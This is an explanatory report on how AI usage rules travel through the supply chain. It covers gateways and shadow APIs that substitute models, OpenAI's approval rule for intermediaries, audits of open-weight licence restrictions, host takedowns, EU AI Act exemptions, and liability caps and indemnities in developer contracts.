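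OpenAI publishes its rules and a history of changes to them, but parents who owned FoloToy's Kumma bear couldn't find out from OpenAI what FoloToy had to fix, or whether the bear still used an OpenAI model. OpenAI's agreement allows it to share information about a suspended customer's abusive content where this is reasonably necessary to protect others from harm. OpenAI could use this power to warn other model developers, so that a suspended company couldn't simply move an unsafe product to a new supplier. It could also negotiate the right to publish the name of a suspended product, the rule it broke and whether the problem has been fixed, as the Bangladesh Accord's successor does with inspection reports for each factory.

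## Resellers and gateways between the developer and the user

A company that loses its account with a developer may still reach the same models through a gateway, a service that gives direct access to other companies' models through its own interface. OpenRouter, one of the best known, offers more than 300 models and reportedly serves over 5 million developers, according to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Gateway customers don't have to sign up with each developer separately. Some gateways also charge less than the developer, or sell in countries where the developer doesn't.

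### One key, many users

A developer recognises a customer by its API key, a secret code that the customer's software sends with every request. Gateways often forward many users' requests under one key, so the developer sees a single customer. If one user breaks the rules, the developer can't block that user without cutting off everyone else who uses the key.

Suppose 50,000 people use a gateway and each sends 100 requests a day. Twenty of them send only forbidden requests. The developer's filter catches 90 percent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It would flag about 51,800 requests a day, compared with 50,000 if all requests were harmless. The developer could easily miss a rise of less than 4 percent. If it did notice and cut off the gateway's key, it would also cut off 49,980 people who had done nothing wrong, and lose the revenue they bring in.

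End-user identifiers would make the 20 users easy to find, since each would have about 90 flags a day, compared with about one for an ordinary user. But the gateway assigns the identifiers, so it could protect a valuable customer by assigning that customer a new one every day.

The gateway itself is much better placed to act. It can close one account without disturbing the others, and it can usually read what its users send, even if they send it encrypted. A gateway of this kind decrypts each request before forwarding it, as *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains, so it can also change a request or an answer on the way.

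### How clouds carry the policy

Large clouds also stand between developers and users, but the two can still have a direct contract. Anthropic's terms directly bind Claude customers on Amazon Bedrock, and its former terms did the same on Google's cloud. By contrast, AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models.

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classes Azure as a documented channel, in which an identifiable company publishes its legal terms, discloses where requests go and sells only in authorised regions. If something goes wrong, the customer and the developer both know whom to contact.

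Some platforms pass on a developer's usage policy by copying it into their own documentation. Databricks, a data company, does this with OpenAI's policy of October 2025. A copy makes the rules easy to find, but it can go out of date, as this one did when OpenAI updated its policy in November 2026.

A developer may have a direct contract with a customer and still be unable to monitor how the customer uses its model. Anthropic, for example, lacks access to customers' content on Amazon Bedrock, so Amazon has to look for misuse there. When a gateway uses OpenAI's own API, OpenAI can read the requests but may not know who sent them, so the gateway has to identify the person responsible.

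### OpenAI's approval rule

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for any "model-access intermediary platform or other service" that gives third parties direct access to its models. OpenAI gives model routers and AI gateways as examples, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

An approved gateway must keep safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected violations and act on them, and coordinate its enforcement. Huxiu reports that OpenAI requires the safeguards because some protections are trained into the model and go wherever it goes, but others, such as abuse monitoring and human investigators, depend on the systems and people around it. A gateway that resells access without these leaves its users with only the protections trained into the model.

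It is less clear what coordination involves. EconoTimes describes gateways aligning enforcement across their services, while Huxiu takes it to mean that a user banned from one gateway should also be unable to use another. Huxiu's version would close a loophole, but it is hard to put into practice. If two gateways each create end-user identifiers by scrambling their own account numbers, the same person will have a different identifier at each, and neither gateway will recognise a user the other has banned. They would need to compare something they both hold, such as a scrambled payment card number, which would make users less anonymous.

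Some gateways have made anonymity a selling point. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched b.ai in May 2026, with blockchain logins and anonymous payment. It had more than 2 million users by early July. Huxiu expects it to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models, because a gateway that can't tell its users apart can hardly investigate them.

The rule doesn't apply to an application merely because it uses OpenAI's models for its own features. If the hospital's supplier had built its discharge software on an OpenAI model, the supplier wouldn't need approval, though it would still have to follow the rest of the usage policy. The boundary is less clear for a product that offers little more than a chat window and a menu of models. A hospital group that runs an internal gateway for its own staff probably isn't serving third parties, but it might be if it let independent clinics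 use the gateway.

Buying access through a cloud provider may not exempt a gateway from the rule either. Huxiu argues that EasyRouter, a gateway launched by the head of the Chinese company Cheetah Mobile, would need OpenAI's approval even if it got its access through Bedrock or Azure. The policy's wording supports this, since the test is whether a service gives others direct access, with no exception based on where the service bought its own access. But OpenAI would probably need the cloud provider's help to find such a gateway, because the gateway's account is with the provider.

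### What unauthorised sellers deliver

Many sellers have no documented arrangement with the developers whose models they offer. Zhang and colleagues studied one group of these sellers, which they call shadow APIs. These services get access with their own credentials, sell it in regions the developer doesn't serve, and don't disclose where it comes from.

The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. They found 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 of which called at least one shadow API. They then searched public code for the web addresses of these shadow APIs, which led them to more papers and more services, and repeated the process until they found nothing new. They identified 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

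Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. A contract with such a seller gives a customer little protection, since the customer might not be able to find the seller to sue.

The researchers then tested eight models on each of three of the services, labelled A, E and H, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one service). To check each endpoint's identity, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83 percent, failed because their answers most resembled a different model's. Three more matched the right model but differed from it substantially.

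The table sorts the 24 endpoints by the model that their answers most resembled.

| Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| The advertised model, without a large deviation | 10 |
| The advertised model, with a large deviation | 3 |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 |
| An older or less capable model from the same developer | 3 |
| A small, freely downloadable model from another company | 4 |

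The last two rows look most like cheating. For example, two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of a small Chinese model, GLM-4-9B. Carelessness or outdated model names may explain some of the four endpoints in the third row, because a seller has little financial reason to supply a larger model than the customer paid for. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of which model ran or what the seller intended.

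Errors in the method probably can't explain the overall result. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, the check wrongly failed 3 percent of honest endpoints. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false failure on average. The trial covered only three kinds of substitution, though, so the error rate could be higher for others.

The worst drop in quality was in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers still passed the identity check at all three services. It got 83.82 percent of questions from the US medical licensing exam right through Google's official API, but only about 37 percent through the three services. Changed settings or instructions could have caused the drop, but the tests can't show whether they did. A deployer that checked only the model's identity would have missed this drop.

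This matters for the information condition. If the hospital's supplier chose a model for its 84 percent score on a medical test but bought it from one of these services, the supplier could learn almost nothing from that score about the product it had built. The developer's safety test results might not apply to that product either. When the researchers sent harmful requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, some endpoints gave more harmful answers than the official model and others gave less harmful ones.

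The researchers chose the three services, not at random, but because each was popular, open to the public and offered all the models being tested. They don't extend the results to the other 14. They also found all 17 through academic code, so they could have missed services that mainly sell to businesses. The 45.83 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often gateways in general supply the wrong model.

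### Prices and repeat tests

Wu and colleagues tested 20 services, which they call relays, on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Ten charged less than the developer and ten charged the same or more. They asked each service factual questions that the official model could answer but cheaper models often couldn't. Seven of the ten cheap services differed noticeably from the official model, compared with two of the ten others. With so few services, a gap this large could still be due to chance (p = 0.07), and this sample wasn't random either. Customers have reason to be suspicious of a low price, but they can't assume that a service charging the normal price is reliable.

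The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of service and model. Seven, or 20 percent, changed from apparently normal to suspicious or the other way round. Some of these changes may be noise in the test, but the results suggest that a single inspection before approval could soon be out of date.

Four services also returned tool calls, which are instructions to carry out an action such as running a program, even though the researchers had told the model not to use tools. None did so in the second round. Such behavior is a reason for a company that builds AI agents to block unwanted actions in its own software instead of relying on the gateway to respect its settings.

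Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads) than the official API did for the same requests. These services may have added hidden instructions or counted tokens differently. Other studies have found some routers tampering with the traffic they carry, although Wu and colleagues did not confirm any malicious additions in the 3,332 responses they screened.

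### What approval can change

The rule makes an approved gateway a regulatory intermediary with explicit duties, and it gives OpenAI leverage over gateways that operate openly. OpenRouter has annualised revenue of more than $50 million, according to Huxiu. Suppose a gateway with $50 million in annual revenue earns 20 percent of it from OpenAI's models and would lose that $10 million a year if OpenAI withdrew approval. If proper safeguards cost $1 million a year, skipping them would save the gateway money only if the chance of being caught and cut off were below 10 percent. The loss would be smaller, and the threat weaker, if customers switched to other models on the same gateway.

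A gateway earns its money from the customers it has to police. OpenRouter adds a 5.5 percent fee when customers buy credit, so a customer who spends $200 a month brings in $11. If an hour-long investigation costs $44 in staff time, it uses up four months of that customer's fees. Such a gateway will probably automate most of its checks and investigate by hand only when OpenAI is likely to notice.

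Sellers who never apply for approval may not face any new penalty. Developers' terms already prohibited reselling API keys, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a shadow API operator who ignores the new rule breaks one more term. Many cheap sellers use pools of accounts, including stolen accounts and subscriptions bought at a discount. Huxiu puts the price of access through these pools at 5 to 30 percent of the official price. Suppose a seller uses 1,000 accounts that cost $4 each. If OpenAI closes 50 of them a day, replacing them costs $200 a day, which a seller taking in $2,000 a day can easily afford.

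An approved gateway presumably can't serve people in countries where OpenAI doesn't sell, so approval won't help them either. Anthropic also has regional restrictions, and EconoTimes reports that the company's November update clarified which people and businesses they cover. These customers can switch to a developer that serves them or stay with a shadow API. Stricter rules may push more of them towards shadow APIs, much as armed groups seem to have shifted to gold.

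Approval will also cost small gateways a larger share of their revenue. If the required safeguards and staff cost $500,000 a year, a gateway with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on them, and one with $1 million would spend half. Huxiu suggests that approval could protect leading gateways such as OpenRouter from competition. OpenRouter should have no trouble paying for compliance, since the payments company Stripe announced in August 2026 that it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion.

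OpenAI also has a commercial interest in whom it approves. A gateway makes it easy for a customer to replace an OpenAI model with a rival's, and cheap resellers take sales from OpenAI directly. Huxiu interprets the rule as partly intended to protect revenue. The same policy update bans using OpenAI's outputs to train competing models. OpenAI justifies the ban on safety grounds, saying that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards, but the ban also protects its business. Gateways handle outputs in bulk, so supervising them helps OpenAI enforce the ban.

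A mixed motive doesn't make the rule bad, but it is a reason for OpenAI to make its decisions public. According to Huxiu, OpenAI promised to base enforcement on documented conduct and risk, and to reconsider a restriction if a company fixes the problem, but gave few details about how this would work. The policy contains no criteria for approval. If OpenAI published its criteria and its reasons for each refusal, a rejected gateway could show that it had met the same standard as an approved one.

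A public list of approved gateways would also let deployers check a seller before building on its service. To keep the list reliable, OpenAI could copy the surprise re-checks from the Gujarat trial by opening ordinary customer accounts at approved gateways and comparing their answers with those from its own API. Wu and colleagues did much the same without any cooperation from the services they tested.

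## Use restrictions in open-weight model licences

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run them without the developer's servers. The developer therefore has no account to close, whereas OpenAI can at least close the accounts that a shadow API depends on. If the hospital's supplier copied an open-weight model onto the hospital's own computers, the software would work without further contact with the developer. So some developers put their usage rules in the licence that comes with the download.

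### How the limits are meant to travel

Ordinary open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use software for any purpose. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), which date from a 2018 proposal, add a list of forbidden uses. According to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), OpenRAIL, a common version, bans uses such as predicting who will commit crimes or predicting people's health to price their insurance. Users lose the licence if they, or anyone under their control, break these rules. Meta includes its own list of forbidden uses in the licence for its Llama models.

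Use restrictions need a pass-through clause because people often modify a model and share the new version. Google's licence for its Gemma models required anyone who did this to give "all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives a copy of this Agreement", as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) quotes it. Suppose a university trains a Gemma model further on medical texts, a software company builds the result into a product, and a hospital installs the product. The university would have to give the software company a copy of Google's terms, and the company would have to give the hospital a copy too.

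The share of licensed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, that use Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) rose from 1 percent in September 2022 to 24 percent in January 2024 (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, 2024). By May 2025, behavioural limits covered only 12.1 percent of roughly 650,000 licensed models (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, 2025). The number of models with limits still grew, from about 42,000 to about 78,000, but the number without them grew faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, put use limits on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

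Some developers publish a use policy separately from the licence, which can make the policy ineffective. Alibaba has a use policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for extra limits. Qwen's model pages don't mention the policy either, so a company could download a model without learning about it. Among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, only 21.2 percent referred to a use policy, and 61.4 percent had permissive licences.

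### How often the terms survive

Researchers can check whether licence terms are passed on, at least in public projects. For *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular models. Since a program can mention a model without using it, they also checked the code against about 11,000 known ways of running one. They confirmed that 136,375 GitHub projects used 6,999 of the models.

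The researchers scanned each project's licence and notice files and sorted the licences into categories, such as permissive, non-commercial and AI-specific. They then applied compatibility rules. Under these rules, a project that used a model with an AI-specific licence had to include that licence's terms, even if the project's own code had a different licence.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5 percent) broke licensing rules. In 85 percent of these violations, the model had an AI-specific licence and the project had a permissive one. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the project also had one in only 0.4 percent of cases.

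The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on which compatibility rules are applied. The European Commission's rules for software licences would flag only 3.2 percent of the links. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the difference to use-based restrictions in AI licences, which traditional rules don't cover. That is a good reason to prefer their rules, but the figure still depends on their reading of what the licences require.

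*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit by the same team, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. It found that applications kept the model's AI-specific licence 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent in the earlier audit. This difference doesn't show that developers became more careful, because the newer audit covered only models that declare their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped its AI-specific licence.

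Copyleft licences, which require people who share a modified program to keep the same terms, did much better in the newer audit. They carried over from model to application 39 percent of the time. Programmers have used these licences for decades, and standard tools can warn about conflicts. AI-specific terms may disappear partly because developers get no such warning.

Use restrictions can also disappear before a model reaches any application. When people publish modified versions of models on Hugging Face, the licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL licences are mostly at the restrictive end, so modified versions tend to lose them.

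Developers also often neglect duties much simpler than making sure that customers don't use a model for surveillance. MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences don't limit how people use a model, but they require anyone who shares it to keep its copyright notice, which means copying a few lines of text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) started with models that came with both the full licence text and a notice, so that applications had something to preserve. Applications kept the notice in only 121 (5.75 percent) of their 2,104 links to these models.

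### What a missing licence doesn't show

None of these figures measures harmful use. A student's project might omit a ban on surveillance but never be used for surveillance, and a company could break terms that it had copied in full. The audits also cover public code on GitHub, so they provide little evidence about commercial products such as the hospital's software. A commercial supplier could put the limits in its customer contract, which a scan of public code would not find. Even in a public project, the scanner may have missed the file that contains the terms.

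Some of the projects may not have had to pass on the terms. The researchers looked for code that loads a model by its name on Hugging Face. Such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone first runs the program. In that case the project's author gives no one a copy of the model, and a court might decide that the author hasn't redistributed it. The licence is posted on Hugging Face, but someone who just runs the program probably won't see it there.

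### Whom the developer could sue

Suppose the software company gives the hospital a copy of a model without the licence terms. If copyright protects the weights, the developer may have an infringement claim against the hospital even without a contract between them, because copyright binds everyone. A licence is permission to do what copyright would otherwise forbid, so someone who copies without permission can be liable.

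Copyright may not protect model weights. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that weights meet the human authorship requirement, and argue that even if they do, they are probably functional objects that copyright does not protect. Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent on this.

Even a valid copyright in a model might not help its owner enforce limits on how the model is used. US law treats some licence terms as promises that the owner can enforce only under contract law. According to Henderson and Lemley, a 2010 ruling allowed a copyright claim for breach of a licence term if the term was connected to the owner's rights under copyright. A ban on using a model to predict crime might fail this test because it has little to do with copying.

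Without copyright, the developer needs a contract, and US courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Hugging Face lets developers require users to accept the terms and share contact details before downloading a model. The developers of an open model released in October 2026 use this feature to record each user's agreement, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). This strengthens the contract with people who download the model from Hugging Face, but it doesn't bind anyone who later gets a copy from them. Gorwa and Veale point out that Hugging Face didn't verify the contact details.

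Courts enforce some open-source licences. Jewitt and colleagues note that in 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the company Orange for violating the GPL, a copyleft licence. The GPL's conditions mostly concern how people share software, which is closer to what copyright covers than restrictions on use are. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues described behavioural clauses as still untested in court.

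### Why the three conditions fail together

Suppose the hospital's supplier switches to an open-weight model whose licence requires a person to review medical output. The developer can count downloads but can't see prompts, outputs or the volume of use, so it can monitor less than Anthropic can on Bedrock. It can terminate the licence, but the supplier's copy will keep working, so the only real way to enforce the requirement is a lawsuit with an uncertain outcome.

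The information condition fails too if someone in the chain has dropped the terms, because the supplier may not know it has to arrange a review. The developer also can't warn everyone who has a copy if it discovers the model confuses two units of measurement. A company that sells access through an API can correct the model on its own servers, but downloaded copies stay as they are until somebody replaces them.

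In the earlier example, reviewing every discharge instruction cost $40,000 a year. Suppose the developer notices one in 100 breaches and successfully sues over one in 20 of those it notices. The chance of punishment is then 0.05 percent, so the review would be worth its cost only if the supplier stood to lose more than $80 million in court. A small company couldn't pay that. If it stood to lose $500,000, its expected loss from skipping the review would be only $250.

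Better monitoring alone wouldn't be enough. If the developer detected every breach but still sued over only one in 20, the expected loss would rise to $25,000, still less than the cost of the review. The developer would have to sue more often or win larger sums, but it has little reason to spend money on lawsuits over a model it gives away.

### Tools for tracking compliance

McDuff and colleagues argue that developers urgently need tools to track whether people follow behavioural licences. They had already built a website that generates these licences from 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. Standard wording makes licences easier to find and compare, but it doesn't show how people use the models.

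Existing code scanners could find programs that use a restricted model, but they are less suited to detecting how people use it. The researchers also suggest tracing a model with methods such as fingerprints, which identify the model, and watermarks, which mark its outputs. A watermark might prove that a certain model wrote a discharge sheet, but not whether a nurse checked it before the patient went home. Public reporting could fill some of this gap, as PIRG's toy tests did, but only for products that outsiders can buy or use.

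Developers could also make the model itself perform badly at forbidden tasks, an option McDuff and colleagues say developers may turn to if tracking fails. This wouldn't depend on anyone reading the licence. But people who have the weights may be able to undo the change by training the model further, and the method can't enforce conditions such as human review.

### Removals by Hugging Face

The site that hosts a model can enforce its licence faster than a court can. Hugging Face's content policy allows it to restrict anything that violates "an applicable License", and Gorwa and Veale describe a 2023 case in which it removed a user's model that apparently generated audio of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Hugging Face's staff cited the licence of the voice-conversion software on which the model was built, which banned illegal, religious and political activities.

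The restriction had followed the software into a new model, as a pass-through clause is meant to ensure. But many countries would regard the model as legitimate satire. Hugging Face at first concealed who had requested the removal, then later said it was the rights holder. It is unclear whether officials also applied pressure. GitHub received a similar request from China in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide. A vague licence term can therefore give a host an excuse to remove lawful speech.

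A host may be able to remove a model without relying on its licence. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a model trained on more than 130 million posts from a hateful message board. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case, but its terms of service let it remove content at its discretion. A licence can still help by giving the host a published rule to cite and the uploader a specific decision to challenge.

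Hosts are best at catching models modified for a forbidden purpose, since the name or description may reveal it. They can't see how the hospital's supplier uses an ordinary model on a private server. Some licence terms are also hard to interpret. For example, OpenRAIL bans realistic depictions of people unless they are labelled as synthetic, so the host has to decide what counts as realistic.

Removing a model from a hosting site also does not affect existing copies. When Civitai, a site for image-generating models, tightened its rules in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading models of celebrities in case the site removed them. In 2024 Civitai launched a storage feature that lets users keep access to models after the site deletes them.

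### The cost of use limits in Europe

A developer that limits how its model may be used can also lose certain exemptions under the EU AI Act. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or provide documentation to companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model.

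The European Commission (2025) states in its guidelines on these rules that an open-source licence must generally permit use for any purpose. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. But developers may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A short clause banning weapon-building would probably be acceptable, but a ban on all political activities, like the one in the singing case, probably wouldn't.

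The developers of the most powerful models have no exemptions to lose, because the exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

For smaller models, losing the exemptions could benefit deployers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer would then have to give companies building on the model documentation of its intended tasks, training data and acceptable uses. An exempt developer must still publish the model's capabilities and limitations, but the hospital's supplier might learn more from the developer of a restricted model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they reflect how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026.

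### The case for keeping the limits

Chae and colleagues accept that developers will struggle to enforce these licences in court, but argue that use policies can still create shared expectations. They want hosts to make people acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, let users report misuse, and restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly argues that RAILs can express ethical commitments but can't govern harmful uses on their own.

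Behavioural licences may also encourage developers to share models they would otherwise keep private. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had released work under such licences, and a common theme was that they wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. Four interviews are too few to show how often a licence changes a developer's decision. When a licence does lead to a release, the public gets a useful model, but people who ignore licences can use it too.

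Use restrictions are most likely to work on companies that would follow them if they knew about them. A hospital's lawyers might well reject software that violated its model's licence, even if the developer would never sue. For companies like this, the main problem is that the terms don't reach them, which is easier to fix than weak monitoring or leverage. Jewitt and colleagues found that choosing a different licence for the project would have resolved 86.4 percent of the licence conflicts between models and projects. In a later audit, they propose that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the licences of everything a project builds on and warn about conflicts. Until the platforms do this, a hospital could ask its supplier for a list of the models in its product and a copy of each licence before signing the contract.

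## Liability caps and indemnities in AI contracts

A hospital may know which models its supplier uses, and on what terms, but not who will pay if a model harms a patient.

A contract can move a duty of care by requiring someone to take a precaution, such as having a nurse check each discharge sheet. It can also move the cost of a failure by specifying who pays for the harm. A firm that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them but may lack the means. For example, a company that supplies an AI tool to a hospital can add a check for wrong doses, but it can't retrain the underlying model that produces them. The model's developer can, but it has less reason to if it has passed the cost of failures to its customers.

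Developers use contract terms to shift costs to deployers. Disclaimers remove promises about quality, liability caps limit what one party can owe the other, and indemnities pass on losses from certain claims.

### What developers promise business customers

Outputs come "as is" under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they do on Bedrock. OpenAI goes slightly further in its May 2025 services agreement, promising that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but it doesn't guarantee accurate outputs either.

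| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | The service matches its documentation |
| Cap on what either side owes the other | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the customer's bills |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
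| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its inputs or to uses that break the rules | Those related to its application, its content or uses that break the agreement |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to cover a claim that its model injured somebody. The customer's promise to OpenAI is especially broad because it covers claims related to the customer's application even if the customer followed every rule. If a patient sued OpenAI over discharge software built on its model, the software's supplier would have to cover OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. The customer's promise to Anthropic looks narrower, but the model works from doctors' notes that the supplier sends, so Anthropic could argue that a claim over a wrong dose relates to the supplier's inputs and is therefore covered. The supplier wouldn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's breach of contract,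 violation of law or wilful misconduct.

Both companies also exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits. OpenAI's exclusion doesn't protect a customer that breaks the usage policies, or OpenAI if it breaks its security commitments. There is no similar exception for a model that gives dangerous answers.

One clause in OpenAI's November 2026 service terms does give customers a reason to use safety features. A customer loses its protection against copyright claims over outputs if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant features. The same terms make users responsible for supervising the company's agentic features and for what those features do on their behalf.

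OpenAI has updated its services agreement since May 2025. The version of 1 January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions that were in the earlier version. Large customers may negotiate better terms privately.

### What has changed since 2023

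The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (October 2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is" and excluded liability for most kinds of damages. Anthropic went furthest, requiring business customers to indemnify it against essentially any claim related to their access to its models, even if they had followed its terms.

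Some people wanted the EU AI Act to regulate only companies at the end of the AI supply chain, expecting small companies with legal duties to demand guarantees from developers. The institute, which campaigns on AI risks, replied that developers weren't offering guarantees and that small companies lacked the power to get them.

Anthropic has since narrowed what its customers must cover. By the end of 2023 it had also joined OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others in protecting paying customers against some intellectual property claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Business customers evidently could get a guarantee when enough of them worried about the same risk, but they haven't obtained a comparable one for accuracy or safety, at least in the standard terms.

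*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 terms of service, licences and usage policies covering nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses into four groups: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and automated or delegated use. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

Under these documents, users typically own what the tool produces but are responsible for whether it is correct, safe and legal. Indemnities and caps vary more. Replit's terms require users to cover any loss it incurs from their use of the platform, while Cursor's terms list narrower grounds for indemnity, such as unauthorised use. Treude argues that this division of responsibility makes sense when a person closely supervises the tool, but less so when an agent plans and carries out a long series of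 changes.

The sample mixes business and consumer documents, so it is a poor guide to what a company pays for access to a model. For Anthropic, the sample uses the consumer terms, which cap liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid.

### Who pays for a $2 million failure

Suppose the hospital's supplier pays a developer $60,000 a year, and their contract caps liability at that amount. The model's output mixes up two units of measurement, a patient takes a dangerous dose, and a court orders the supplier to pay her $2 million. The supplier can recover at most $60,000 from the developer, which is 3 percent of the award, and must pay at least $1.94 million itself. It may recover nothing, because it would have to show that the developer broke a promise, and the developer made no promise about accuracy.

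If the supplier has only $300,000 and no insurance, the patient bears most of the loss. The table applies if the developer pays up to the cap, the patient is the supplier's only creditor, and the supplier has agreed to cover claims like hers against the developer.

| Whom the patient sues | What the supplier can pay | Patient bears | Supplier bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The full amount | $0 | $1.94 million | $60,000 |
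| Supplier | $300,000 | $1.64 million | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Developer | The full amount | $0 | $2 million | $0 |
| Developer | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $1.7 million |

The last two rows also assume that the law gives the patient a claim against the developer. The cap doesn't limit her claim because she never agreed to it. The cap doesn't apply to the indemnity either, so the developer can make a solvent supplier pay the whole bill, but it would recover little from a bankrupt one. The contract could require the supplier to carry $2 million of insurance, which would protect both the patient and the developer.

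The cap can also reduce how much the developer would spend to prevent the accident. Suppose 1,000 suppliers use the same model on these terms, and the flaw gives each a 1 percent chance per year of a $2 million accident. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the developer's expected liability to its customers is at most $600,000. The developer would therefore save money by leaving out a $5 million fix, unless it expected the accidents to damage its reputation or victims to sue it directly. A supplier with $300,000 to lose has an expected loss of only $3,000 a year, although the expected harm to patients and suppliers is $20,000 a year for each supplier using the model.

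Developers have a reasonable case for caps. The $2 million in damages is more than 33 years of this customer's fees, and the developer may not know that the customer works with hospitals. If the developer had to cover every accident, it might pass some of the cost of a medical company's risk on to a company that writes advertisements. The customer, by contrast, knows its own product and can buy insurance for it. This argument is strongest for mistakes the customer can prevent, such as skipping human review, and weakest for flaws in the model.

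### Can rules for deployers make products less safe?

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how a developer and a deployer divide the work of making a product safe. In the basic version, the firms first agree how to share revenue. The developer then raises the product's safety, and the deployer can raise it further. Revenue is proportional to the final safety level, and each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. The firms care only about profit and always obey safety rules, but either can leave the market if it would lose money.

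The table applies the model's formulas to the simplest case, where revenue equals the final safety level, each firm's cost equals the square of the safety it adds, and the firms share revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
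| 0.40 for the deployer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a minimum, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. A minimum of 0.49 makes it slightly less safe, because the developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 even without help. The developer therefore stops investing and still collects half the revenue, while the deployer does all the work for a tiny profit. A minimum of 0.4 lowers safety by a fifth.

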